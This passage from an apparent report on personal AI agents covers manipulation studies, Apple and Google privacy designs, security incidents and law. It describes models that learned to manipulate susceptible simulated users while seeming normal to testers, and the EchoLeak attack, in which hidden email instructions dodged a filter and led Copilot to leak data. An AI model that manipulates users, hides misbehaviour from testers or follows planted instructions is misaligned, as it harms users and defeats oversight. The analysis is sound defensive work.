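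This is the closest test here of whether personal data help an AI manipulate its user. The published averages and their spread suggest that the profile plausibly changed the chatbot's influence toward a harmful aim by between about −4 and +5 points. That range rules out a doubling of the chatbot's influence, but not a moderate increase, such as 50%.

Advertising research also suggests that AI can be persuasive without knowing its audience. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared adverts written by AI with adverts written by humans. When both were tailored to personality, people chose the AI's adverts 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. When both used general principles such as authority and scarcity, people chose the AI's 59.1% of the time. The AI's advantage therefore did not depend on tailoring, but the study never compared tailored adverts with generic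 ones, so it doesn't show that tailoring is useless.

If the danger comes mainly from the aim, exposing the aim should help. Smith and colleagues built an interface that labels manipulative replies, highlights the wording and explains which hidden aim it might serve. In a trial with 488 people and a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, those who saw the labels moved 78% less towards that aim. A small model on Ruth's phone could be a good way to run such a monitor, provided the company supplying the agent did not control the monitor. However, every chatbot in the trial was manipulative, so the result doesn't show whether false alarms would also put people off honest advice.

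### Averages and susceptible people

A small average effect could hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a detailed user model let an agent move one user in 20 by an extra 40 points and made no difference to the rest. The average would rise by only 2 points, well within the uncertainty of Shen and colleagues' results.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) showed how an AI could come to behave this way without anyone intending it. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to manipulate those users and behave normally with the others. This fits the theory, which predicts that a model has an incentive to influence users when its developer rewards approval. The manipulation would be hard to detect, because a tester who was not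 susceptible would see nothing wrong.

The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people are susceptible or how easily a model could identify them. Sabour and colleagues did find that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful purchase. Ruth's private messages would reveal far more about her self-esteem than a first conversation with a stranger would. Personal context might therefore be most useful to a manipulator for deciding whom to manipulate and when. The trials with real people did not test this, because the AI was told to persuade everyone in a group and the results were then averaged.

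### The missing trial

The trials that varied personal data used fairly shallow information and brief contact. The longest trial used richer information but did not vary it.

| Trial | What the AI knew about the person | Did this vary between conditions? | Contact with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Yes | One debate of about ten minutes |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, sex, politics and religiosity | Yes | Six short posts |
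| Wei and colleagues | Changes in heart rate and pupil size | Yes, along with the instructions | Four conversations of 6–8 minutes |
| Shen and colleagues | Questionnaire on background, personality, values and goals | Yes | One conversation of 5–10 exchanges |
| Sabour and colleagues | Personality traits | No | Three conversations of at least ten turns |
| Velez and colleagues | Preferences imported from another AI, where people had one | No | Twelve weeks |

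Akbulut and colleagues varied a chatbot's memory over five days and studied how people felt about the chatbot and about sharing information with it. They did not study whether the chatbot could steer people towards a hidden goal.

None of the trials cited here tested whether an agent gains more influence over a person when it has a detailed private model of them, built from months of their messages and habits. A safe trial of this would need a low-stakes choice, such as which of two equally good calendar apps to install. Every agent would have the same hidden preference for one app, but only a randomly chosen half could consult the user model.

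## Deployed systems: products, incidents and surveys

Nobody has run that trial, but companies are already building agents around detailed private models of their customers. Apple and Google have published a good deal about where these agents keep personal context. Their documents are good evidence of how the companies designed their systems, but not of whether users get better advice.

### Siri in iOS 27

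In June 2026, Apple announced Siri AI, a much more capable version of its assistant (Apple, 2026), and released it on 14 September. It can search a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen and take actions in other apps. Sullivan (2026) describes a demonstration in which a presenter asked it to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri looked up the schedule online, found a mention of coconut cookies in old messages, wrote an invitation that included the recipe and prepared to send it to a group chat.

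Siri's search index and the software that carries out its actions work entirely on the device. Siri's model of the user therefore seems to consist mostly of searchable records, though Apple says Siri can also imitate how a person usually writes to each recipient. If Ruth normally sends her manager short bullet points, Siri will draft her next message to the manager the same way, though that style would suit a resignation letter less well than a status report.

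Siri uses models on the phone when it can. The phone sends harder requests, with any data needed to answer them, to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's confidential cloud. According to Apple, the servers return the result and keep nothing. The company may still record a request's approximate size, the features involved and the time it took, without linking these to the user's account. Some requests also lead to a web search. Siri's conversation history syncs through iCloud, so if Ruth talks through the job offer on her phone, anyone who can unlock her iPad may be able to read the conversation.

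Private Cloud Compute originally ran only in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google Cloud for the most demanding work, including tasks in which an agent uses tools. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features* reports that some apps ask the user's permission before sending data there. Apple still controls the software, and its devices will send data only to servers running code Apple has approved. For components that could leak data if someone tampered with them, the check relies on at least two independent vendors, so a single dishonest vendor could not fake it.

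Apple publishes the server software and gives security researchers tools and access to live servers for testing. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher, told Sullivan that few customers could inspect this code, but publishing it lets experts and regulators check the company's claims. But in June, Apple acknowledged that the servers in Google Cloud would get their full protections only gradually. Sullivan concluded that users largely had to trust Apple's claims until outsiders could inspect those servers.

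Users can turn on and export a log of the requests their phone sends to Private Cloud Compute. The log can show Ruth how often Siri used a server, but she has no comparable way to check the server itself. Requests pass through relays run by two outside companies, Cloudflare and Fastly, which hide the sender's identity from Apple. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* also points out that if both companies colluded with Apple, they could identify a particular user and direct that person's requests to a compromised server.

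These protections are still much stronger than those for ordinary server requests. Apple's February 2026 terms, *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, predate Siri AI and allowed the company to keep transcripts for up to two years and review some of them. Apple stored the transcripts under a random identifier that changed several times an hour. That makes it harder to connect a transcript with a person, but one that names Ruth's manager could still identify Ruth.

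### Google's vault and its planned cloud memory

Google is developing protection on the phone and in the cloud. The on-device part is Android on-device AI seal (AISeal), the hardware-isolated vault described at the start. Ang and Jiang write that an assistant's data may include a knowledge graph, a map of connections between a person's emails, messages, appointments and app activity. Ruth's might link her migraine notes to her travel dates. Such a graph would be more useful than separate records, both to her and to a thief.

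Several AI services can share the vault, and internal controls limit what each can access. Phone makers can use their own databases instead of Google's example. The vault protects Ruth's records from the rest of the phone, but she must still trust the services inside it. Google has obtained a high-level security certification for the software layer that isolates the vault's memory.

The cloud part is Private AI Compute, which lets Google's Gemini models process personal data on protected servers. It has so far been stateless: it erases everything when a task ends. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced a memory that would persist between tasks.

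Pogorelec explains that each user's memory would be stored in an encrypted database on Google's servers, while the keys would exist only on that user's devices. When the assistant needed the memory, the device would open an encrypted channel to a protected region of a server. The server would briefly decrypt the data, answer the request, save anything new and encrypt the memory again. Google could store Ruth's entire user model without being able to read it.

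Google argues that a list of facts and preferences, a common form of assistant memory, doesn't provide enough context for continuous help. Short extracts also often increased sycophancy in the studies described earlier, but it is unknown whether Google's fuller memory will reduce it.

| | Siri AI | AISeal | Private AI Compute with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays on the device | The search index and tools for acting in apps | The protected store of personal context | The keys that unlock the memory |
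| What leaves | Harder requests with the data they need, web searches and synced conversations | Only finished answers leave the vault, but other software could send them off the phone | The encrypted memory and the requests |
| Who might read it | Someone who unlocks a device or defeats the server's protections | A service allowed into the vault, or someone who defeats its isolation | Someone who obtains the keys or defeats the server while it has the data unlocked |
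| What outsiders can check | Published server software and live test servers | The certified isolation layer | A public record of the server software, a technical description and an audit |

Before announcing the cloud memory, Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the overall design and selected components of Private AI Compute. In its *Public Report* (2025), NCC Group considered its coverage reasonable but listed gaps, including parts of the attestation process. It also found that the timing of traffic might help an attacker get around the relay that hides users' internet addresses. That finding is useful, but a review of selected components can't guarantee the security of the whole system, especially after Google adds a permanent memory.

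### Why personal data is leaving the phone

Both companies have moved from keeping sensitive data on the phone towards sending it to servers where they say they cannot read it. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes on-device processing as the traditional way to protect material such as encrypted messages and the contents of a screen. It argues that assistants require more advanced reasoning to anticipate a person's needs.

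Sullivan cites a *Bloomberg* report that the largest model behind Siri came from a version of Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters. If each parameter took up half a byte, as in the compressed 12-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, the weights would fill 600 gigabytes. That is 50 times the 12 gigabytes of memory that an iPad or Mac needs to run Apple's best on-device model. Better compression will help, but phones won't run the largest models soon.

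The other reason is continuity across devices. Google's example, which is not yet a product, is someone viewing assembly instructions through smart glasses and then opening them on a laptop. Continuity alone doesn't require a memory that servers can decrypt, because devices can exchange encrypted copies. Apple already syncs some of Siri's personalisation this way. A cloud memory makes more sense for glasses and watches, which have little capacity to store a full copy or run a model that can use it.

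This change makes privacy harder for a user to check. Ruth can disconnect her phone from the internet and see whether her assistant still works. If it does, she has some evidence that it doesn't need a server. With a confidential cloud, she depends on the chip makers, her phone's automatic checks and the experts who examine the published software.

Small mistakes in these systems can undo much of the protection. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes Trail of Bits's security review of Private Processing, Meta's confidential cloud. The reviewers found that a malicious server could give each user a different encryption key and so work out who had sent a request. Meta had left out a safeguard that the relevant standard required. Apple avoids this problem by recording its keys in a public log, so everyone can check that they received the same ones.

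### Self-hosted agents and assistants held by a provider

OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent, keeps its memory in files on its owner's computer, where the owner can read, edit and delete them. But if the owner connects it to an ordinary cloud model, it sends the relevant parts of those files with its requests. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a workshop report, notes that most memory systems use outside models even to summarise, filter and retrieve memories. An OpenClaw user can therefore have less privacy than a Siri user.

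Some model providers promise "zero data retention", meaning that they delete each request after processing it. Unlike the protections of a confidential cloud, this is usually a policy that customers can't verify. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) cites evidence, published by the security company Dragos in November 2026, of privacy failures at several providers, including for requests that specified zero retention. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, responded by removing 125 model endpoints from its zero-retention list. Storing files locally couldn't have protected users whose agents had already sent the contents to one of those providers.

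Technical checks could replace some of this trust. Kerner reports that Cohere, an AI company that sells a confidential cloud to businesses, plans to publish the software that runs its models. Independent auditors could then check whether the software logs or exports customers' data.

With assistants such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, the provider holds the user's context. This lets the assistant use the strongest models and follow its user across devices, but it also gives the company more opportunity to use the data for its own purposes. Google's Private AI Compute should prevent the company from reading data processed there, but the ordinary Gemini app stores conversation history with Google by default, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation explains in a guide to turning it off.

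Stanford HAI's workshop proposed that each user keep one memory that different assistants can query. A control layer would give each assistant only the items it needs, log access and let the user withdraw permission. It would also separate what users have said about themselves from what a model has inferred. Ruth could let a travel assistant see her preferred seat without revealing her migraines, and she could correct a model's mistaken guess about why she wants a new job.

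Such a memory could also make agents more faithful, because users could more easily leave a bad one. If one provider holds two years of Ruth's context, she may tolerate some flattery or advertising to avoid starting again. The provider has more reason to serve her well if she can take her memory elsewhere. The workshop offers a plausible design but no evidence that people would use it. Earlier personal data stores attracted few users, partly because they were difficult to host, and the companies with the most data benefit from keeping it.

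### Three security failures

Recall, a Windows feature Microsoft announced in May 2024, shows how local storage can create a new risk. It would take a screenshot every few seconds, extract the text and let users search their past activity, all on their own PC. Before its planned release, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont showed that the extracted text sat in an ordinary database that malicious software on the PC could copy. Disk encryption gave little protection, because Windows unlocks the disk when the user is signed in.

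In June 2024, Microsoft made Recall optional, added stronger encryption and postponed the launch, then released a redesigned version in April 2025. Because Recall stored its data locally, a breach at Microsoft wouldn't expose every user's activity at once. But the original design would have gathered months of passwords, private messages and web pages in one place on each PC, including things the user had since deleted elsewhere.

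A similar weakness led to an actual theft from an OpenClaw user. In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock reported that malware had copied the agent's files from an infected computer, including an access token, cryptographic keys, and text files with the agent's instructions and memory. The malware searched for files likely to contain secrets, and OpenClaw's happened to match, though the malware wasn't written for OpenClaw. Although the user lost far more than a password, storing the files locally limited the theft to that one user.

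The third failure, which did not involve access to anyone's device, was EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put private information into the address of an image. The employee's browser would then try to load the image, which would send the information to the attacker. The employee didn't need to open the email or click on anything.

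The instructions avoided one of Microsoft's filters by addressing the employee and never mentioning an AI. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. Local storage wouldn't have prevented this attack, because the assistant had permission to read the data. It might also have slowed the repair, since Microsoft could fix Copilot on its own servers, whereas many owners of a local agent would have to install an update.

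Sullivan warns that the new Siri meets the three conditions for this kind of attack that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". It can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out. The party demonstration involved all three, since Siri read the user's messages, searched the web and prepared an invitation. Encryption cannot remove this risk, but Siri could reduce it by asking for approval before it sends anything. Ruth would still need to notice anything in a message that didn't belong there.

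### What people are willing to share

Surveys give only a rough idea of how much access people want assistants to have. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, about three-quarters were willing to let AI help them at least a little with day-to-day activities, and about six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. However, the question about help did not mention access to messages, health records or bank accounts, so someone who would let AI plan dinner might still refuse to let it read their email.

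How people use their phones doesn't settle what they would let an assistant access. Klosowski (2026) points out in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* that Apple has merged Siri with Spotlight, the phone's ordinary search, so someone who pulls down the screen to find an app now also opens Siri. A company could easily count this as demand for a personal assistant, though the person may only have wanted the app. A chat history that is on by default could be misread in the same way. To learn what people would accept on reflection, researchers would have to survey them about particular records, explain who could read those records and what the assistant would do with them, and then compare the answers with the settings people chose.

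### Who sets the agent's aims

Keeping personal data in a vault or a confidential cloud does not determine whose interests an agent serves. Apple's original requirements for Private Cloud Compute come closest to doing so, because they allow the servers to use personal data only to fulfil the user's request. This restricts how the company uses the data as well as who can read it, but an answer that fulfils the request can still favour a particular product.

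Advertising gives companies a reason to slant their assistants' advice. In October 2025, Meta announced that from December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the content and adverts they see. It said it wouldn't use conversations about certain sensitive subjects, such as health and politics, to target adverts. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. It promised that the adverts wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers wouldn't see users' conversations.

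OpenAI's two promises address different risks, because a company could keep conversations from advertisers while still letting adverts influence its answers. Software on Ruth's phone could even choose the adverts, showing her one from a recruiter because she was unhappy at work without revealing this to the recruiter or the company. Apple said in its February terms for Siri that it doesn't use transcripts to build a marketing profile, which removes one commercial incentive, though Apple still sells its own products and services.

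Stanford HAI's workshop also warned that companies tend to optimise personalisation for short-term engagement. It suggested that conversations with AI might deserve protection similar to lawyer-client confidentiality. That would help to keep Ruth's conversations private, but it would not stop the AI from giving her advice that serves the company's interests.

A legal duty of loyalty would address the aim directly. The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed requiring companies entrusted with people's data to act in those people's best interests. Under this rule, a company couldn't use Ruth's worries about money to push her towards a job that earned the company a commission. Her consent wouldn't necessarily excuse the company, which matters because few people read the terms they accept.

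The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have criticised a related proposal to treat technology companies as fiduciaries, people such as trustees who are legally required to put someone else's interests first. They argue that a company's directors already have duties to its shareholders, which conflict with users' interests when the business depends on advertising. Legislators could state which duty takes priority, but a company might then have to change its whole business model. Courts would also struggle to decide what is best for Ruth, for the same reasons her agent does. They could more easily enforce specific rules, such as a ban on secret commissions, than a general duty to give good advice.

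The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

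The law covers manipulation that is either the purpose or the effect of a system, so a company can break it without intending harm. This matters because a model can learn from users' feedback to manipulate them, as Williams and colleagues found in simulations. But the Act's introductory text makes clear that lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself, and a regulator must show that significant harm was at least likely. An agent that repeatedly frightened Ruth about her savings until she took an unsuitable job might break the law, but one that only praised her first idea or listed a sponsor's vacancy at the top probably wouldn't.

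Enforcement is also harder when an agent keeps its records on the user's device, because an investigator can't compare thousands of conversations unless users hand them over. Ruth could hand over hers, but she might not suspect anything. In Sabour and colleagues' trial, most people whose assistant had a hidden aim didn't.
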